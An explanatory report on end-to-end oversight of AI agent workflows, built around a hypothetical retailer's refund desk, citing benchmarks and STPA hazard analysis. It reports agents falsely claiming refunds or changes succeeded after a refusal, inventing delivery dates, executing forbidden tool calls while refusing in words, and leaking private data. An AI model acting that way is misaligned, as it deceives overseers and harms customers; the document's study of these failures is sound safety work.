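# End-to-end oversight of AI-driven workflows: prompt collection, output use and automated actions

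## The parts of an AI-driven workflow

An AI-driven workflow is a chain of software and people in which the output of a language model triggers other software. The language model, or simply the model, is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to respond to text with text. The workflow starts by collecting a request and ends with an effect on the world, such as a changed database record, a payment, an email or a public post. Overseeing the workflow means watching the whole chain, since the model is only one part of it.

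An AI-driven workflow has six stages. The workflow collects a prompt, which is everything the model receives in a single request. It adds data to that prompt and has the model generate text. Some of the text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out, such as a database query or an email. A step is an outward action if its effect leaves the workflow. Finally, the workflow records what happened. Real systems often repeat the middle stages several times before anything reaches a customer.

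### From chat products to workflows

A few years ago most people met language models only as chat products, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* calls "simple question-and-answer machines". The user typed a question, the model answered, and a person decided what to do with the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly says in the glossary of its programming tool Claude Code that a chat assistant returns text that the user has to apply. Two filters covered most of what could happen, one screening the user's message and the other screening the model's answer. A bad answer could mislead its reader, but it could not itself take an action such as cancelling an order. Safety concerns about language models have historically centred on harmful or inaccurate content (Stein 2026, *How are AI agents used?*), which is what these filters look for.

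Then developers began connecting models to other software. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, dates the first phase to roughly 2023 and 2024, when developers wrote pipelines that called the model at fixed points with fixed kinds of input. As models became better at planning and using tools, developers let the model pick the next step. A model that chooses its own sequence of tool calls to complete a task is an agent.

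Stein's figures cover 177,436 publicly available tools for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. Some of these tools only read or analyse data, while others change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. The second group's share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether anyone called the tools after downloading them. About 90% of the downloads were for software development, so the trend describes programmers' tools much better than those used on support desks.

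### A retailer's support desk

A hypothetical retailer runs its customer support on such a workflow. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| In one day | Number | Outward actions |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets handled | 10,000 | none |
| Emails sent to customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Refunds issued, averaging $40 (100 of them above $100) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Public notices about delays | 20 | 20 |
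| Total | | 12,020 |

The refunds come to $80,000 a day. The workflow also reads the order database, but this does not count as an outward action because it changes nothing outside the workflow. The retailer's model decides which records to look up, whether to request a refund and what to write, so it is an agent, though a fairly confined one.

The provider is the organisation that supplies the model, and the deployer, here the retailer, is the one that uses it in its own workflow. European Union law defines a provider differently. Under the AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is any body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that builds its own support system on someone else's model may therefore be a provider in law, while still being a deployer in the sense used here.

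The two organisations also see different parts of the workflow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably group the separate requests it receives from a customer's software into sessions. When Claude orders a financial trade, the company cannot tell whether the trade took place. The retailer's provider would similarly receive a request that mentions a refund but would not see the payment.

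In one of the 10,000 tickets, a customer asks for a refund because the $40 desk lamp she ordered has not arrived.

### Collecting the prompt

A customer types a message into the support form on a retailer's website. The workflow combines the message and whatever the form attaches to it (her name, email address, perhaps a photograph) with the retailer's standing instructions for the model.

Such instructions resemble a staff handbook. For example, *τ-bench* (2024), which tests models in simulated support conversations, includes a retail policy that requires the model to find the customer's account by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. The model may help only one customer per conversation. Before it changes an order, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit "yes".

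The prompt also contains descriptions of the available tools. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains that these descriptions go into the system message, the part of the prompt that holds the operator's instructions, and are billed as input. The prompt is therefore much longer than what the customer typed, and she sees very little of it.

Suppose she pastes her full card number into the form, thinking it will speed up the refund. The form accepts it, and the workflow sends it to the provider. A check on the model's reply would miss the problem, because the reply discusses only the lamp, and the check would run after the card number had already reached another company's servers.

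### Adding data

It is not clear from her message whether the lamp is lost, late or with a neighbour, so the workflow fetches the order record, the courier's tracking notes and the refund policy, and adds them to the prompt. It may do this before the model runs or in response to the model's tool calls.

The harness is the software that runs the model, passes it data and carries out its tool calls. The term does not yet have a settled meaning. Anthropic uses it for the model's instructions and guardrails, and lists the tools separately. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a stricter test with four conditions. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, and give the model an interface for perceiving and changing something outside itself. It must also manage what enters and leaves the model's context, and contain at least one control that does not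 depend on the model obeying it. Liu distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, databases and other systems the agent acts on. For the retailer, the order database is part of the environment, and the code that queries it is part of the harness.

The risk here is that the data is false. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested this on simulated versions of ten business systems. In one task, a user asked for the status of a support ticket and told the agent to check two chat channels for updates first. The ticketing system listed the ticket as solved, but the researchers had placed false messages in both channels saying that someone had reopened it. Each of 19 models did the task three times, and in 47 of the 57 runs the model wrongly reported the ticket as open. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided the error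 in all three runs, and in one it noted that the ticket's history showed no reopening.

The benchmark runs on a commercial product that the paper also presents, and the researchers designed its tasks to make mistakes more likely. Its counts are evidence that these faults occur with current models, but not of how often an ordinary support desk would encounter them.

If a courier's note wrongly recorded that the lamp was delivered, the model would write a clear, polite refusal that agreed with every record in its prompt. A reader could not detect the mistake from the wording.

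### Generating text

All the model does is process the whole prompt and produce text, which may be a reply to the customer, a tool call or both. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model has no memory between calls and needs a harness to execute any tool call it produces.

The reply might tell the customer that a replacement lamp will arrive on Thursday when no record contains a delivery date. Sadon and colleagues included a similar task in their benchmark, in which a customer asks for a date that does not exist. Across the whole benchmark, they found that 93 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer contained promises, dates or credits that no record supported. A check that reads only the reply cannot catch this kind of error, because telling an invented date from a real one requires the order record.

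### Calling tools

OpenAI describes tool calling as an exchange in five steps, and refunding a lost order happens to be one of the example tools in its guide. For the lamp the steps would run as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the prompt, with a list of tools that includes one for refunds.
2. The model returns a tool call naming the refund tool, the order number, the amount and the payment method.
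3. The retailer's own software executes the refund.
4. The harness sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its final reply, or asks for another tool call.

The third step is the important one because the model has only produced a few words in a fixed format, and the retailer's software moves the money. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built around this division, in which the model proposes an action and the host application authorises its execution.

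A tool call can be well formed and still break a retailer's rules. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a simulated case in which a customer returns a tablet worth $989.70 and wants the refund on a Mastercard. The retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, and this customer had paid with a gift card. A call for the Mastercard refund would have included a real order number and the right amount, so someone could find the error only by comparing the call with the payment record.

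### Acting outwardly

At this stage, the workflow's actions take effect outside it. The payment service transfers $40, the mail server delivers the email, and if the courier is late across a whole region, the website publishes a notice.

Some of these steps are hard to reverse. Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' software and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as classified by Claude. That average across all agents is a poor guide to the hypothetical retailer's agent. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually revert a change, and customer service made up a few percent at most. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which the retailer's agent does 10,000 times a day.

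Whether a text discloses sensitive data can depend on who receives it. The customer's name and order number belong in the email about her lamp, but in a public notice about delays they would expose her purchase to anyone who visits the site. Sadon and colleagues counted 249 runs in which a model sent sensitive data to the wrong audience, or tried to. Their grading depended on the recipient. Patient data sent back to the clinic that owned it did not count as a disclosure, but a patient's identifiers in a chat channel open to many employees did.

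*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) contains a simulated refund case with the same fault. The customer's profile held internal flags that ruled out a direct refund, and the model wrote in its planning notes that the reply should not reveal them. The reply began suitably but then disclosed the flags, in the kind of detail that a supervisor would need and that would have been acceptable in a message to one.

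### Keeping records

As the ticket moves along, the workflow records each step. The linked records from one run form a trace. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives a sample log from a support desk. The log holds a session identifier, the agent's name, the customer's question about a refund on order 44119, the refund policy file, and the answer that the order fell outside the 14-day window. Someone who later doubts the answer can use the policy file to look up the rule behind it.

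A record may also be based only on the model's own account. For example, the payment service may refuse the lamp refund because the card has expired, but the model's closing summary still reports the refund as issued. The workflow then stores the summary and closes the ticket. De Macedo treats this failure, in which an agent reports a success that did not happen, as the practical reason for defining harnesses carefully.

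False claims about actions or records were also the most common fault that Sadon and colleagues found. They appeared in 290 runs, and each of the 19 models made at least one. Typically the model attempted a change, the test system refused it, and the model then told the customer or a colleague that the change had gone through. In most tasks the refusal included an explicit statement that nothing had changed. The count excludes claims that a model sent together with the attempted change, before it could have known about the refusal. A check on the closing summary would find a sentence that is true of nearly 2,000 other tickets that day, but for this ticket the retailer's files now show a $40 refund that the payment service never made.

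## Why a safe model does not make a safe workflow

Developers usually call a model safe if it refuses harmful requests and rarely writes anything harmful. They test for this on the model alone, before anyone connects it to an order database or a payment service. A model could pass every such test and still refuse the lamp refund because of a courier's false note.

### The argument that safety is not a property of models

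Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is the phishing email, which a fraudster sends to get people to open a harmful link or attachment. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to read the attached file, as ordinary emails between colleagues do every day. Only the attachment is malicious, and the fraudster doesn't need to show it to the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

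Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Against phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They do not claim that training models to refuse is useless, and they make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

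In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) objected to ruling out either the model or the system around it, as a general rule, as a place for safeguards. He argued that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that deciding which takes skill.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, as a correction to the original essay shows. Narayanan and Kapoor had first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. They withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether someone consented. But they added that many developers refuse to generate any nudity, which they considered a worthwhile trade, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. This seems to concede O'Keefe's point that a safeguard in the model can make sense even when the model cannot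 recognise the harm, provided that little is lost when it wrongly refuses requests.

The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect their argument to be weaker for accidents and for prompt injection, where a model treats text in a document or message as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. The retailer worries mostly about accidents. Unlike a fraudster, who withholds context from the model, the retailer can supply it by including the order record, the refund policy and the customer's payment method in the prompt.

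This helps only partly. A record may be false, or an employee may refund the lamp by hand after the model reads the record but before the payment goes out. Each record the retailer adds is also one more that the model could disclose to the wrong person.

### Which harms the text reveals

For each possible fault, the retailer can ask what someone would have to know in order to recognise it.

| Fault in the support workflow | What someone needs in order to recognise it |
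|---|---|
| The reply threatens or insults the customer | The reply |
| The reply contains a full card number | The reply |
| The reply promises delivery on Thursday when no date exists | The reply and the order record |
| A public notice names a customer and her order | The notice and its audience |
| The agent looks up a different customer's orders | The tool call and whose records this ticket permits it to read |
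| A $40 refund goes out for a lamp that the retailer has already refunded | The tool call and the refund record at the moment of payment |

O'Keefe is right about threats and card numbers. The provider can train the model to avoid them, which benefits every deployer, and a text filter can catch much of what remains. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the notice, the lookup and the duplicate refund, because the same words or tool call would be correct on another ticket. More generally, Wybitul (2025) describes a large grey area between clearly benign and clearly harmful requests, where whether an output is harmful may depend on who asked for it and why.

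A better model would still help prevent the duplicate refund by detecting the earlier one in the record. But the payment service can check the order at the moment of payment and refuse a second refund, whatever the model outputs. Similarly, the code that publishes a notice can check who will receive it, while a filter on the model's text cannot. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining safeguards in the training data, the model and the deployed system, because each fails in characteristic ways when used alone.

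Even a check that considers the recipient would miss some disclosures. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes replies that each comply with the rules but together disclose something that none of them discloses alone. A stranger might learn from one ticket that a customer has ordered a lamp, and from another which street the courier is delivering to. Someone would have to compare the two tickets to find the problem.

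### Refusing in words while calling the tool

A model's safeguard is of limited use to a deployer if it affects what the model writes but not which tools it calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and asked for data that the rules prohibited. In one pharmaceutical case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules but also queried the clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings.

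All six models did this in some runs. Even when the instructions told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, it happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs with a forbidden request.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, after all the tool calls had finished, so some of the models may have read the data and then declined to pass it on. Declining at that point limits the damage from a database query, but it would make no difference for a refund, because the money would already have been sent.

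The share of runs without a forbidden call depended on whether the operator's instructions urged caution, urged the use of tools or did neither. It varied by 21 percentage points for the most consistent model and by 57 for the least consistent. Deployers write those instructions, so a provider cannot determine from its own tests how the model will behave in a particular workflow. When the researchers added code that blocked forbidden calls, all six models leaked less personal data, although they attempted the calls as often as before.

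*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a similar result from 2,304 prompts. In some cases, the model's behaviour with tools did not match its refusals in chat for up to 66% of the requests it had refused.

Training can sometimes narrow the gap. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers further trained small models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. For three combinations of model and training method, the refusals carried over to tool calls and harmless requests still worked. With other models the training backfired, and two of them stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. These results give O'Keefe some support, though each comes from a single training run. A deployer would still have to test the tool calls separately.

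### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers in older industries have long had to show that a whole machine is safe in the place where people will use it. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) draw on that experience to divide AI safety work into upstream and downstream. In upstream work, developers test what a general model can do, have experts try to make it misbehave, and then retrain it or add filters. They look for dangers that do not depend on one application, such as help with building weapons. Downstream work concerns a system in use. Engineers start from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, and work out which failures could cause it.

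McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, maintenance staff are probably most at risk, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Because the robot is the same in both places, engineers could not work out which safeguard to build by studying the robot alone.

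The same error rate can also do more harm in one part of a workflow than in another. Suppose the retailer's model makes a mistake in 0.1% of its outward actions. At 2,000 refunds a day, that is two wrong refunds a day, worth about $80, which the retailer might accept. At 20 public notices a day, it is one wrong notice every 50 days, but that notice could list customers and their purchases, and anyone could copy it before the retailer took it down.

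McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about upstream tests. Traditional engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas attempts to get past a model's safeguards can succeed in tens of percent of cases. They point out that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the model is used for.

One of the downstream methods applies easily to the lamp. In a hazard and operability study, engineers consider how each flow in a plant could deviate from its design, with the help of prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". Applied to the $40 refund, these suggest:

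- a refund that the payment service never makes
- a refund for a lamp that has arrived
- a refund of $400
- a refund to the wrong card

None of these needs a harmful sentence from the model.

McDermid and colleagues want downstream engineers to learn from upstream tests which deviations to expect, though they say this link still needs research. The retailer could already do a little of this. Sadon and colleagues found that models sometimes generate promised dates that no record supports, so the retailer might hold any email containing a date missing from the order record.

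They also warn about common mode failures, in which several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. Two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. If the retailer uses a second copy of its model to check refunds, the copy may misread the refund policy just as the original did. Code that compares the refund with the payment record does not have that weakness.

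### What a check of final outputs misses

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how many leaks of private data a deployer would miss by checking only what leaves the workflow. They designed 1,000 scenarios, split evenly between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and in each one gave the model far more private data than the task required. A typical scenario held 29 private fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers, and the task needed three of them. They counted a leak when a field the task didn't need appeared in a channel they were measuring.

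Five models ran the scenarios: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model did every task both as a single agent and as a team of two, in which a coordinator handed work to another agent. The researchers excluded 21 incomplete traces, leaving 4,979, each covering both versions of a task.

Their software can record seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, inputs to tools, results from tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. They measured final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory at full scale. To find leaks, they searched for planted markers and for standard formats such as card numbers, and used a language model to detect paraphrases, which made up 82% of the leaks.

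With two agents, at least one of three channels leaked in 68.9% of runs. Messages between the agents leaked in 68.8%, shared memory in 46.7% and the final output in 27.2%. With a single agent, the final output leaked in 43.2% of runs, so an auditor who read only final outputs would have preferred the two-agent system. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent produced a clean appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

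They state that output-only audits miss "41.7% of violations". The number is correct, but it is a share of all runs, not of violations. The table below separates the two. The figures marked "about" and those in the last column are derived from the published percentages.

| Outcome with two agents | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of leaking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output leaked | about 1,354 | 27.2% | 39.5% |
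| Final output clean, but an internal channel leaked | 2,076 | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| No measured channel leaked | about 1,549 | 31.1% | |

The 41.7% is 2,076 divided by all 4,979 runs, including those in which nothing leaked. An audit of final outputs would have missed about 60% of the runs that did leak. The 27.2% and 41.7% add up to 68.9% because every leaking run belongs to exactly one of the two groups, so the paper's note that the two figures are not additive is wrong.

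Even the 60% figure is a percentage of runs rather than of individual leaks. An auditor who finds a leak in the final output may still be unaware of a worse one in the messages that led to it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked less than Mistral Large, but an audit of final outputs would have missed a larger share of its leaking runs (88%, against 51% for Mistral Large). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest leak rates of any model, at 3.3% of runs in final outputs and 28.1% between agents. Mistral Large's final outputs leaked almost half the time.

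Half of the scenarios contained no attack, yet messages between agents still leaked in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks.

In a smaller test without attacks, a filter on final outputs cut leaks in those outputs from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that also removed private fields from the internal channels. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the failures occurred where the agents legitimately needed to share the data.

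These rates are a poor guide to how often any particular workflow leaks. The models date from 2024, and the full-scale test used only one team structure, a coordinator and one worker. The setup also seems to matter a lot. In a separate attack-free test of four common frameworks, messages between agents leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but the rate was 69.3% even in that experiment's attack-free runs. They also call their rates lower bounds because their detector missed some leaks, but in a test it wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages, an error that would inflate the rates.

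The comparison between one agent and two is also uneven, because a single agent sends data to tools and writes logs too, and the researchers did not measure those channels at full scale. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, private data reached outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. This figure is probably more relevant to the retailer, whose workflow has only one agent.

### Whether needless sharing inside a workflow matters

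AgentLeak counts it as a leak when someone on a support desk mentions a customer's address to a colleague in refunds who doesn't need it. Few people would call this a leak, and it is natural to object that an internal message harms nobody if no outsider reads it.

El Yagoubi and colleagues accept part of this. They say that their benchmark mainly measures the sharing of more data than a task needs, rather than actual breaches, in which an unauthorised person obtains the data. But they argue that needless sharing makes a breach more likely, because an attacker may take over one of the agents or a log may keep the data for longer than intended. Needless sharing may also be unlawful in itself, because data protection rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to use only the data they need. They leave the decision to each organisation, and allow that one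 which fully trusts its agents and secures its logs may accept the sharing.

This is a fair answer, but it means the 68.9% measures exposure, not harm. How much the exposure matters depends largely on who runs the other agent. If the retailer runs its own refund agent, and that agent can read the customer's address anyway, a message containing the address adds little risk. If an outside payment company runs the agent, the address has already left the retailer.

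### Tests with newer models

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a single agent and newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its 62 scenarios involve a fictional user named Emma, whose assistant can read her email, calendar, contacts and files. In one, Emma asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is ill, and the search of her calendar and email also returns fertility appointments. Across the seven models, final messages leaked in 24% to 40% of scenarios, but 82% to 94% contained a violation at some earlier point.

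Ngong and colleagues count violations more strictly than AgentLeak does. They count one when the calendar returns the appointments, even if the assistant never mentions them, and also when Emma types more than the task needs. Many of the violations are therefore the fault of the tool or the user, and improving the model would not remove them. When the researchers graded by keyword search instead of using a language model as the judge, GPT-5's measured violation rate fell from 82% to 53%.

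*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute over internal sharing by counting a leak only when protected information reaches an outside recipient who should not have it. The study tested current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 936 tasks across applications such as email, calendars and Slack. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a candidate, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager a sensitive background-check record.

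The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's harness. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so a retailer that measured only completed tickets would not have noticed the leaks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) likewise reports that most leaks happen on steps where the agent completes its task but shares more than the recipients are authorised to know.

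These rates do not represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked, worded them to invite oversharing, and did not give the agents the privacy rules. They also graded only what the agents sent or wrote to outside recipients, so their figures cannot be used to update AgentLeak's comparison between final outputs and internal channels.

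Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code but on 43.6% in OpenClaw, another harness. When each agent did every task five times, the share of tasks that leaked at least once was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than after a single run, so one clean test is weak evidence that an agent won't leak.

The agents were also much better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any context. On average they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. An order for a desk lamp is more like a booking than a card number, so the retailer would have to decide who may receive order details and enforce that decision in the software that sends the message.

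## Mapping the workflow and naming who answers for each step

Before the retailer can add a check to the software that pays refunds or sends emails, it has to know which software does this, who supplies it and who is allowed to change it. A map of the workflow records these facts, along with the workflow's parts, the data that moves between them, the outward actions at the end and the name of someone who can stop each action.

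### Drawing up the map

The retailer can build the map in five steps, in this order:

1. List every component and its supplier. The retailer's list includes the support form, the harness, the model, the order database, the courier's tracking notes, the payment service, the mail server, the website and the log storage. Invoices and the harness's settings are better sources for this than anyone's memory.
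2. Draw the data flows, with an arrow for each transfer that shows what data moves and which company receives it. The card number that a customer pastes into the form would appear here, on the arrow from the retailer to the provider.
3. List every outward action the workflow is able to take. If the refund tool can also change a customer's address, address changes belong on the list even if the instructions never mention them.
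4. Rate each action by whether the retailer can undo it, who sees it, how much money it moves and what data it contains.
5. Name one person who answers for each action and can stop it without asking permission.

The people who do the work should help draw the map. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of public AI systems, the researchers asked participants only to map the system, then did a full safety analysis themselves using the map. At the retailer, the most useful participant might be a refunds clerk who knows that colleagues sometimes issue refunds by hand.

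The retailer can borrow rating factors from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). These include whether an agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are easy to reverse. The framework gives the example that emailing an outside party is harder to take back than scheduling a meeting. The retailer also needs to consider audience and value, which the framework does not list as separate factors.

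| Outward action | Can the retailer undo it? | Who sees it | Money moved | Data involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Partly, if the customer agrees to pay it back | One customer | $40 on average, sometimes over $100 | Order and payment method |
| Email | No | One customer | None directly | Name, address and order |
| Public notice | It can delete the notice but not the copies | Anyone | None directly | Region and length of delay |

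Keeping the ratings separate is better than adding them up. A total would probably rank the public notice lowest, because it moves no money and should contain no personal data, yet a mistake in a notice reaches the most people. The retailer should also consider the effect of a repeated mistake. If refunds are spread evenly over the day, a fault that paid each one twice would cost about $3,300 an hour.

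### Asking how each action could cause harm

The ratings show how bad a wrong refund would be, but not how one could happen. To find out, the retailer can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineer Nancy Leveson's method for finding how accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Safety engineers use it in aviation and for autonomous vehicles.

The analysts first decide which losses to prevent and identify the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback they receive. For each command, or control action, they ask when it would be unsafe. Finally, they look for the causes of unsafe control actions and write constraints to prevent them.

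Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. Its main example is an aircraft's automatic brake, which could fail to brake on landing, brake during take-off, brake too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed enough. The table below applies these four ways to the retailer's refunds.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
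|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent requests no refund when the courier has lost the lamp | The customer does not get money the retailer owes her |
| Given | The agent requests a refund when an employee has already refunded the lamp by hand | The retailer pays money it does not owe |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent requests a refund while the lamp is out for delivery | The retailer pays money it does not owe |
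| Stopped too soon or continued too long | During a courier strike, a manager turns on automatic refunds for a region and leaves them on after deliveries resume | The retailer pays money it does not owe |

The last row applies only to actions that have a duration. A single refund has none, so its example is a setting that stays on. A refund of $400 for a $40 lamp belongs in the second row, because the handbook treats a wrong amount as one way of giving an unsafe command.

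Each entry has to name the real circumstances that make the action unsafe. "The agent requests a refund when it believes the lamp is lost" would be a poor entry, because the mistaken belief is a cause, and the analysts look for causes afterwards. The tracking notes might be wrong, or the harness might have given the model an old copy of them, and the retailer would fix these two faults in different places.

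Entries also stay in the table when a safeguard already exists. The payment service may refuse duplicate refunds, but STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard could fail.

The hazard and operability prompts in the previous section turned up some of the same faults. STPA adds the question of who gives the command and treats people as controllers too. In the duplicate refund, both the agent and the employee can order a payment, and neither controls the other. The handbook warns that each controller may then make assumptions about what the other is doing. One possible constraint is that every refund, including manual ones, must go through the same check at the payment service.

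The handbook claims that its four types are provably complete. Even if they are, the analysts still have to think of the circumstances. If nobody in the room knows that employees refund orders by hand, the duplicate refund will be missing from the table.

### STPA for agents that use tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, but its email to colleagues discloses the appointment, even though no attacker is involved and no tool has malfunctioned.

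Doshi and colleagues look for such faults in advance by listing the people the agent affects, including those who never use it, and asking what each of them values. They then turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information for a user who values privacy, or a late update for coworkers who value prompt notice. They write requirements to prevent the losses that matter most, and turn these into rules that software can check. For example, no email may contain details that are private from its recipient, and an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

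The rules can forbid an action, require it, allow it without asking the user, or make the agent ask first. Software outside the agent would apply them before each tool call. For the retailer, one rule might forbid a second refund on the same item, and another might require an email after every completed refund.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were absent but none when they were in place, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is evidence that the agent can still do its job under the rules, but they had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because the email rule has no effect if nothing marks the medical appointment as private.

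The software around the model needs the same analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to find hazards. The analysis identified several hazards in the tool, including a call to the model that nobody logged and a report that the tool emailed while errors were still unresolved. Neither depends on which model the tool uses. The analysis found these hazards with STPA's usual four types of unsafe control action, although the paper says classical STPA never raises them. They came up because the analysts applied the method to their own tool, which people normally leave out. The retailer should likewise put its filters, approval screens and logs on the map.

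### Faults between the parts

Suppliers test their own components, so the faults nobody tests for tend to be between components. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" to describe how components affect one another along a supply chain. They consider both the technical side, where each component changes what the next one receives, and the organisational side, where each company can usually see and control only the parts it manages.

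They illustrate this with a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and his passing remark leads to a formal report.

Neumann and Singh also mention a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it and a third builds the application. They do not trace a fault through this arrangement, but one could occur in the retailer's workflow. Suppose the retailer rents its model through a cloud host instead of directly from the provider. To protect customers, the host replaces any 16-digit number in a prompt with asterisks, because it is probably a card number. The retailer then switches from 8-digit to 16-digit order numbers. The agent can no longer read the number of the lamp order, so it looks up the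 customer by email address and refunds her latest order, a $150 chair that arrived last week.

| Party | What it sees | What it controls | What its own test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | None of these requests, because the host runs the model | The model's training | The model finds the right order when it has the order number |
| Host | The prompt and the model's output, but not the payment | The filter | The filter hides card numbers |
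| Retailer | The ticket, the tool call and the refund | The instructions, data and tools | The agent refunds the right order on old test tickets |

All three tests pass. A test of the whole workflow with a new order number would reveal the wrong refund, so the retailer doesn't need the idea of a cascade to find this fault. Neumann and Singh accept that tests of a whole application can detect such effects, but they argue that these tests often cannot identify the cause. Here the test would not identify it, because the retailer's records contain the prompt from before the filter changed it, with the order number intact, and only the host can see what the model received.

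A test can also go out of date. The host could introduce the filter a week after the retailer's test without changing anything in the retailer's own software. The retailer therefore needs the host to disclose any step that alters a prompt, and to give notice before changing one.

Neumann and Singh's paper presents an argument without measurements, so it cannot show how common these faults are. They expect agents to make the faults harder to find, because an agent that picks its own tools may assemble a different chain for each task. The retailer's agent has a short, fixed list of tools, which limits this problem.

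### Responsibility under the EU AI Act

Article 25 of the AI Act covers responsibility along the supply chain, and Article 26 covers deployers' duties. Both mainly concern high-risk systems, a category that covers uses in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into certain regulated products. A support desk that refunds lamps is probably not high-risk. The transparency duties in Article 50, which include making sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, apply whether or not a system is high-risk. They have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

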